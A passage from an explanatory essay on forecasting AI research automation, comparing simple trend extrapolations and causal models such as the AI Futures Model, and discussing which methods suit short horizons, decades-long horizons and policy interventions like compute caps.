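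Meanwhile, they added several simpler forecasts beside the model. All of them estimate when a company would rather dismiss its human researchers than give up its AI ones:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | late 2027 |
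| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model of a software feedback loop | sometime in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7x | February 2027 |

For the last row, the forecasters ran the model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs that reproduced the acceleration. Since even Kokotajlo's version gave that acceleration less than a 4% chance, the remaining runs rely on inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely. Also requiring that AI had sped up progress by only 1.2x in May pushed the date later, because it ruled out many of the runs with the fastest growth.

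The simple methods are easier to check, but they are not independent evidence, because several depend on Anthropic employees' reports of their own productivity. Lifland and colleagues warn that those reports may be too optimistic. The methods also differ in what they hold constant, so a forecaster who prefers a simple method still has to choose which quantity to extrapolate. Extending the current rate of progress gives a date in 2027, while Cotra notes that extending the acceleration implies superintelligence within a year.

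### Matching the method to the question

For forecasts of up to about a year, with no known change in budgets or methods, a line through recent data has been hard to beat. The main risk in 2025 was giving too much weight to data from before reasoning models. At this range, a causal model helps mostly in deciding where the relevant data begin, as when Epoch AI fitted reasoning models separately.

Over a decade or more, the slope becomes the largest source of error, and neither trend lines nor causal models have a good record of predicting when AI milestones will arrive. Cotra's model was more useful than a single line would have been, because other people could find the faulty input and replace it. It would have been even more useful if she had given a wide range for the input she knew least about.

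There is almost no track record for forecasting the effects of interventions, such as a cap on training compute. A line through past data gives the same forecast with or without the cap, so forecasters can't use it to estimate the cap's effect. They can use a causal model, but nobody has yet tested one against a large, deliberate cut in compute. Forecasters could best prepare by publishing two predictions before such a cut, one assuming it goes ahead and one assuming it doesn't. Only one of the predictions could be scored afterward, but that would still be the first such test of the models.
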